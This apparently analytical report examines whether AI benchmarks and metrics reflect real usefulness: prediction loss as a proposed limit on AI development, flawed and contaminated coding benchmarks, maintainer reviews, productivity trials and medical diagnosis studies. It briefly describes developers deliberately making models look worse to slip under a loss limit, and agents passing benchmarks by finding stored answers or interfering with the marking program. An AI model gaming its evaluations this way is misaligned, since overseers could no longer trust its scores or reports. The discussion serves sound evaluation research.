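| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so loss and index score rank these two models in opposite orders. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had almost identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

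Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two models in the table that were not trained to reason at length, follow the expected pattern, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and a higher score. Loss may therefore still be a good measure of a base model's strength, but the figures are strong evidence against using it to measure the capability of a finished product.

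Pachocki had already conceded this blind spot, but Kaplan's figures show how large it is. Mowshowitz points out that loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Anyone tracking OpenAI's models by loss alone would have missed most of the progress in that period.

The examples are limited evidence because Kaplan chose them to make a point, and a handful of models can't show how closely loss and capability correlate in general. The index is also Anthropic's own, and most of its benchmarks are private.

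### What companies would do under a limit

A limit on loss gives a company that wants to continue development a reason to make its model look worse than it is, whereas benchmark makers usually worry that developers will make models look better. Kaplan objects that a developer can alter the score by changing how it trains a model or formats the test.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, yet it could be extremely capable. In a less extreme version, a developer could make the correct token about 22,000 times less probable at one position in a hundred, which would raise the loss by 0.1, enough to turn 0.70 into 0.80. An auditor who looked at individual tokens would notice this trick. It would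 be harder to object to a developer who left certain kinds of code out of pretraining and taught them later.

Even honest companies that could not lower loss any further could still make models more capable through reinforcement learning, so Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push development in that direction. oaoage reports Kaplan's concern that this could be more dangerous, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the pause to look for better training methods, then progress quickly once the limit moved.

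Vladimir Ivanov, then at the research group Aether, estimated how much progress a limit would leave untouched. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with openly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well their base models predicted text published after all of them had been trained. Ivanov then fitted the equation

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

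using scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index and a version of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer. The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace remained at fixed loss, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

A 10-point gain takes nine months at 13.3 points a year and about 17 months at 6.9. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to leading companies' private models. Such a limit could still be worthwhile, but companies under it would probably move researchers and computing power into reinforcement learning, and the gain at fixed loss could then exceed anything in Ivanov's data.

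Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores, which is evidence that loss contains useful information. Ivanov also measured loss separately on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the main result changed little. This weakens Ord's objection to using code, at least for open models. But the sample is small, and newer models tend to have lower losses, so it is hard to separate the effect of loss from the effect of time.

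### Two measures that disagree

Kaplan's comparison tests loss against Anthropic's index, but neither measure has been validated. The comparison shows that they cannot both be good measures of a finished model's general capability, but it doesn't show that the index is a good one. Pachocki could answer that benchmarks overrate models trained on problems that a computer can mark, which is close to Lewis's objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index. But loss could be a good measure of finished models only if long reasoning added nothing to their ability, and Pachocki agrees that it adds a lot.

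The measures also show progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, but OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in an index of its own.

Some of this disagreement may come from grouping companies together. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, whose models then led the index. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. If the two companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, each sped up once, and the industry did not speed up twice. This would explain the timing of the accelerations on the index but not the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss.

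METR has suggested an explanation for that too. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, it proposed that benchmark results depend on how well the base model predicts text and how well the finished model uses extra output, such as pages of reasoning. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two. Loss reflects only prediction, while the indices let models write at length and so reflect both. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and proposed it after the disagreement it is meant to explain. If it is right, rerunning the benchmarks with a strict limit on output should make scores follow loss more closely.

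Companies could use prediction loss to limit AI development without settling what intelligence is, if loss reliably predicted danger. Cronbach and Meehl's employer could similarly use a block test without caring about blocks. The companies would need evidence that models within a given loss limit cannot, for example, evade monitoring, however much reinforcement learning they receive. Pachocki's proposal does not include that evidence, and the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that it would be hard to find.

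Kaplan would instead measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent, so a decision based on them requires less inference. They are also harder for outsiders to check than the loss on a fixed set of text, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment of its research showed. Anthropic has offered to share data with OpenAI and others.

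## Coding scores and useful software

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about which number best summarises a model, but neither number shows whether the model's work is useful. Researchers can check usefulness more directly in software than in most fields, because programmers keep records of which code changes they accept and what they release. Studies from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to compare a well-known coding score with the judgement of the people who run software projects, and with how much working programmers get done.

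### How SWE-bench Verified marks a code change

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue (usually a bug report or feature request) on GitHub, a code-sharing website. A programmer then wrote a fix, and the project's maintainers approved it and merged it into the code.

The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a program then runs two sets of tests, which the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other checks that the change has not broken anything that worked before. A model solves a problem only if its change passes every test, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

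The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and many of its problems were unclear or unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. The resulting benchmark combined real bugs and automatic marking with some human quality control, and developers began to report their scores on it whenever they released a leading model. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of its problems were flawed.

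The score measures how often a model's changes pass these tests. Readers often take it to mean more, for example that a model that scores 60% can fix 60% of the issues in real projects.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting it

In the six months to February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the problems explained the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems.

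The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name was not in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the issue. One problem came from a change that had fixed three bugs, but the model received a description of only one.

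OpenAI chose 138 problems that a strong model found hard, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500, which exceeds Epoch AI's estimate even if the other 362 have no flaws. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

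Some models did have information that the problems didn't supply. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while reasoning about one, it recalled the software version that had introduced an option the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced an original fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a fix from only the problem's ID number.

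These examples prove that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its problems in training. The evidence for this is good for differences of a few points between leading models, but weaker for the large gains of earlier years, when most of the sound problems were still unsolved.

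OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It can do so because some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

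Agents can exploit weak marking as well as benefit from it by luck, because they often work on the computer that holds the tests or runs the marking program. Auditors have found agent benchmarks on which a program could score well without doing the tasks, for instance by finding stored answers or interfering with the marking.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a sound test checks only what code does. Maintainers also care whether other people can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it will cause trouble later. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to review 296 AI-written changes as they would any other contribution. The changes covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written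 each change.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all of these years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect, so if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the inconsistency of human reviewers.

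The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a disregard for the project's style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, so a ranking by tests alone overstates its relative performance.

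METR told the maintainers to ignore any requirement for new tests, which helped the models, since human contributors often have to write them. But the models got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually receives comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults.

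Forecasts depend on whether this gap is growing, and METR's data are too imprecise to tell. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores based on the maintainers' decisions, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that held the record when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

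### FrontierCode: marking for acceptance

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developer also wrote down what a change would need for the project to accept it.

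Some of these criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise it gets a mark between 0 and 100%, which also depends on lesser qualities such as readability. Ordinary tests check what the code does, and a language model judges style. Other checks reject changes that touch unrelated files and test whether the evaluated model's own tests fail on the old code, as they should. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, to avoid OpenAI's "get_annotation" problem.

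One task was to add a single function and use it to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but if someone later changes the function, the lines of one warning could end up in different places. The maintainer had made this grounds for rejection, so the solution scored zero. Another maintainer might have accepted it, since METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that others had accepted.

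FrontierCode 2.0 followed in October 2026, with 43% more blockers and tasks from 55% more projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says the new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a good programmer would infer. For example, a model asked to fix a bug in one part of the code should also fix the same bug in a neighbouring part. Cognition tested eight models, including its own SWE-2, on both versions.

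| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The top two models kept their places, but Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third to sixth, which suggests that the company did not design the new version to favour its product. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon grew from 7 points to 19. Models that look nearly equal on one set of requirements can therefore differ greatly on a stricter set, even when both sets come from the same company and use the same marking method.

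Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best published score, 49.1%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports the figure from Anthropic's own comparison, which puts GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The comparison is uneven, since Fable ran at a very high reasoning setting and Carbon at a medium one. More reasoning does not always help. Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 a task, than at the cheaper setting below it.

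A score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable's changes. Because failed changes count as zero,

score = share of changes that pass every blocker × average mark of those that pass

If passing changes earn an average mark of 90%, the share that pass is 0.491 / 0.9, or about 55%. The share can't be lower than 49.1%, because no change can earn more than full marks.

The score also depends on which tasks are included. On the first version of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These numbers alone can't show whether the model was ready for a particular company's code. Lu and colleagues also give no score for human contributors under the same rules, and METR's 68% shows that the human score could be well below 100%.

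FrontierCode has better evidence about content than SWE-bench Verified, because the people who decide what to merge wrote the criteria. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates that version "Not enough info". A direct test of the marking would be to send a sample of the models' changes to maintainers who did not write the criteria, as METR did, and compare their decisions with the scores.

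### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

Acceptable code is useful to a programmer only if getting it from a model takes less effort than writing it. METR tested whether it does in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on large, well-known open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do on those projects anyway, such as bug fixes and new features.

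For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. Without random assignment, developers might have used AI mostly for tasks that suited it, and the comparison would have measured differences between tasks instead of the effect of AI. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. AI increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The table applies these percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

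| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

According to METR, the slowdown surprised its researchers and other experts partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the later finding about maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading, correcting and discarding the rest. They also knew their own code very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. METR's time-horizon research also found that knowing the code gave maintainers an advantage over outside contractors.

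The trial is strong evidence about these developers using the tools of early 2025. It was small, and it did not cover beginners, new projects or unfamiliar code. It also provides little evidence about today's agents, which can work on a task for hours without help.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero effect.

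METR believed that the true benefit was probably larger, because its sample had become biased. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI makes no difference, the researchers will find no saving, however carefully they time the work.

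The time spent on a task had also become harder to define, because a developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. The hours between start and finish no longer measure how much of the developer's attention the task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment instead of relying on these estimates.

The two trials partly support the argument from rapid progress. The finding of a 19% slowdown was out of date within about a year. But the same progress spoiled the method that had produced the best evidence, because developers who depend on a tool are reluctant to give it up for half of their work.

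### More code, but not as much more software

Studies of whole companies and markets avoid this problem because nobody has to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

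This is good evidence that the extra code was not obviously broken, but weaker evidence that the developers did twice as much useful work. The firm had set a target for output, and programmers can increase the number of changes they make by splitting their work into smaller pieces. A low reversal rate is also an easier standard to meet than the one METR's maintainers applied. Clumsy code that works may stay in place for years and slow its owners down whenever they edit it.

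In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in activity, each release involves more than twice as much activity as before.

Some of that activity may go into bigger or better releases, in which case the 30% understates the benefit. Some may produce code that is still waiting for human review or that nobody ends up using. The download figures are evidence against the most optimistic reading, though people have limited time to try new software, and a better version of an existing program need not attract more users. Either way, releases grew much less than the amount of code.

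### What newer models fixed, and who can tell

Newer models now write code that passes the tests on most SWE-bench Verified tasks. The quality of their code has also improved, as METR found between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The slowdown of early 2025 has probably disappeared too, although the second trial can't show what replaced it. But the best model still misses half of the available marks on FrontierCode 2.0, and data from 2026 show a gap between writing code and releasing software.

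The developers in the 2025 trial were experts who had just done the tasks, yet they thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. Using AI may feel faster because it takes less effort, or because waiting for a model is less tiring than typing. It is unclear whether developers have become better at judging the effect since then, partly because those most convinced of the benefit were the least willing to let METR test it.

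Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about the testimonials that accompany new models. Franzen reports that an engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had finished, in a few days, projects that the team had spent weeks on with other models. Anthropic selected this account, and the engineer had no comparison group, though the account may well be true. Franzen points to how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent, both of which a team can measure for itself.

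## Medical exam scores and help for patients

Software maintainers can inspect code a model wrote before they accept it, but someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache usually can't judge the answer and may act on it within minutes. Developers and journalists have often cited scores on the exams that doctors take as evidence of models' medical ability.

### How exam scores came to stand for competence

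MedQA, a benchmark published in 2021, has multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In a typical question, the test-taker reads a few sentences about a patient and chooses the diagnosis or the next step. The pass mark for people is about 60%. Models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

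Medical licensing exams are convenient benchmarks because a computer can mark them and they have an official pass mark, which licensing authorities use to help decide who may practise. But, as with IQ tests, the same score means less for a model than for a person. A model can pass without a doctor's years of supervised practice, so passing doesn't show that it has reached a doctor's level.

The exam format also leaves out much of a doctor's work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of diagnosis give the symptoms, history and test results all at once, with a list of possible answers. Such tests can hide a model's tendency to settle on a diagnosis too early, order tests indiscriminately or cling to a first guess. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-author of the paper, said that "real patients don't come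 with ABC answer options" (quoted in Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*).

### The Oxford study of public use

Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache at the cinema with friends. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

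The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and listed the conditions they had considered.

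The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a participant in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
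| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people assigned a model. Fewer than 34.5% of the people assigned a model named one, so the control group's rate was at most about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name a serious "red flag" condition.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

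In a summary on their institute's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. This fits the study's results on identifying conditions but overstates its results on choosing the level of care. The level of care matters more for a patient's safety, and the study found neither benefit nor harm there.

### Where the conversations failed

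The table shows two drops in how often a relevant condition was named. On average, the models named one about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation. Participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which is the larger drop. Even if every correct answer came from the model, participants kept the correct suggestion in only about half of the conversations that contained one.

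To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant left important information out of the first message, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask about them. Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as whether stress could be the cause.

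The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In another, the model told someone in the UK to call part of an American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

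Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the roughly 34% expected from choosing among the models' suggestions at random. One participant trusted a model because it "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information to check the model's answer against it later.

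### Did exam scores or simulated patients predict the results?

Bean and colleagues then tested whether exam scores predicted how well participants did. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and gave them to the three models. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the exam score with participants' results.

The models usually passed the medical exams. Their exam scores were higher than participants' success rates at identifying conditions in all 30 combinations, and higher than their success rates at choosing the level of care in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time.

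The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so knowing that a model did well on exam questions about a condition did not help predict whether people using the model would recognise the condition. This is stronger evidence against the exam than the gap between the scores, because an exam with consistently higher scores could still predict performance in practice. However, the study included only three models and ten scenarios, so it could have missed a modest correlation.

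Some developers use simulated patients to make testing more realistic without the cost of recruiting people. The researchers also tried this, replacing each participant with a language model prompted to play the patient and consult one of the three assistants. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%.

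The simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right level of care either in all ten trials or in none. Among GPT-4o's users, a simulated score 10 points higher corresponded to a human score only about 3 points higher on level of care. For the other two models, the relation was weaker, and for naming conditions there was no relation. A developer who relied on these simulations would have overestimated how much the models helped and had little idea which scenarios were dangerous.

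### What newer models could change

The study's participants used three 2024 models between August and October of that year, and newer models had replaced all three by the time the paper appeared. Rapid progress is a good reason not to quote the 34.5% figure as the success rate of today's chatbots. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound and expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but they don't know whether people who use those models will do better.

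Better medical knowledge could not have helped much with identifying conditions, because the models already named a relevant one about 95% of the time when they had all the facts. A newer model would have to be better at drawing out symptoms, giving similar advice to people with similar complaints, and making clear which possibility matters most. Recent models may well have improved at all three, but a multiple-choice exam cannot measure those skills.

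However, the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. Better judgement by the models could therefore help people with that choice, even if the conversations did not improve.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft's newer benchmark, SDBench, requires the model to gather the facts itself. An October 2026 study in *Science* used SDBench to compare doctors with Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO decides what to ask the patient, then which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as results arrive.

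Each case starts with a summary of two or three sentences. The system or doctor being tested can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file but reveals only what they ask for. If a requested test is not in the file, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model, the judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as with the right diagnosis.

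Nori and colleagues checked the gatekeeper and the judge in their 2025 version of the study. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Doctors also marked a sample of diagnoses themselves and mostly agreed with the judge.

In that version, MAI-DxO was a single language model playing five doctors. One ranked the most likely diagnoses, another chose tests, a third argued against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracked costs and a fifth checked the panel's work. In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same o3 model, generated a question about whether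 the patient had swallowed sanitiser, ordered a blood test that confirmed it, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The Science study used two sets of cases. The first contains 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which doctors originally published for teaching. The second contains more typical emergency department cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that these come from hospital records with patients' identities removed. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

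| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical | 80% | 47% |

The comparison with physicians depends on the rules. In 2025 the team barred physicians from using search engines, partly to stop them finding the published cases, and they scored 20%. In the later study, physicians scored 14 points higher with textbooks and online references than without them. The physicians were also generalists working alone, whereas in practice a family doctor would send many of these patients to a specialist. Microsoft has not compared MAI-DxO with a hospital team.

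Even so, the result is much better evidence of diagnostic skill than an exam score, because the system had to decide what information to seek and when it had enough to make a diagnosis. Its lead was smaller on ordinary emergency cases than on the very hard ones, but still 33 points. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the earlier result, because MAI-DxO did about as well on 56 recent cases, most of which appeared after the underlying models' training data ended.

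### What the simulation leaves out

None of the journal cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would suspect a disease in someone who did not have it. This rate affects what share of the patients flagged by a tool are ill. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious disease, and that a tool detects it in eight of them. If the tool also wrongly suspects the disease in 10% of the other 990, it raises 99 false alarms, and only about 7% of the patients it flags have the disease. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, about 44% of them do.

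The gatekeeper is also an unusually good source of information. It replies in clinical language, never omits a symptom and always answers the question asked. The Oxford study found serious failures in this exchange of information when people used a model. GPT-4o was in both tests. Working alone, it got 49.3% of the journal cases right in 2025, more than the best of the 21 doctors, who got 41%, but it gave members of the public no measurable help with common conditions. These results are compatible because the model questioned a complete case file in the journal test, whereas ordinary people had to question the model in the Oxford study.

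The simulation ends with a diagnosis, so it can't show whether patients would recover sooner. Its cost estimates also leave out pain, delay and the risks of the tests. The study supports a claim about diagnosing simulated cases, but the title of Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), refers to a much broader ability.

### Real cases and doctors who use AI

Another study in Science, published in April 2026, used real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on cases the hospital's emergency department had already treated. They graded the model's diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to hospital admission.

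In emergency cases, o1's diagnosis was correct or close to correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The comparison covered 76 cases, so the 12-point gap is about nine patients. The test was more realistic than one based on published teaching cases, because real records contain gaps and irrelevant details that those cases leave out. But hospital staff had already examined the patients and recorded their findings. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, recommends using such models to supplement doctors' judgement until researchers have tested them on new patients during their care.

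A hospital that buys such a tool will usually give it to doctors, so the hospital needs to know how well doctors perform with it. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In the other, physicians who used a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than those who did not. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

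These averages don't measure whether doctors notice wrong advice. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 patients and use a tool that correctly diagnoses 900 of them.

| | Doctor is right when the tool is right (900 patients) | Doctor is right when the tool is wrong (100 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 720 | 50 | 77% |
| Doctor B | 765 | 5 | 77% |

Both doctors do worse than the tool, which is right 90% of the time. Doctor A rejects a good deal of correct advice but avoids half of the tool's errors, while Doctor B avoids almost none of them. A hospital that relies on doctors as a safeguard needs someone like Doctor A, but it cannot tell the two apart by their total scores.

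As models improve, it gets harder to measure how often doctors catch their mistakes. If a model is right 98% of the time, a trial with 200 patients will contain only about four wrong answers. Researchers can deliberately add wrong advice to simulated cases, but doctors who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has given no start date. The study would test the system on real people's accounts of their symptoms, which SDBench leaves out. The study would not show whether doctors make better decisions with the system's advice, because the physicians will make their assessments independently.

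### What a buyer or doctor can infer

A hospital choosing between leading models learns almost nothing from their exam scores, because the models now all have near-perfect scores. A low score would still be a good reason to reject a model, since a model needs medical knowledge to help patients, even if that knowledge is not enough.

MAI-DxO's results justify piloting it as a second opinion on difficult cases, where doctors have already gathered the facts and can check its reasoning. The pilot should record how often the system finds a diagnosis the doctors missed, how often it leads them to investigate a disease the patient does not have, and what they do when it is wrong.

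A health service that wants to offer a chatbot to the public should first give the actual product to people with varied backgrounds and compare them with people who use what they have at home, as the Oxford team did. Higher scores on medical exams or SDBench can't replace this trial, because neither test involves members of the public.

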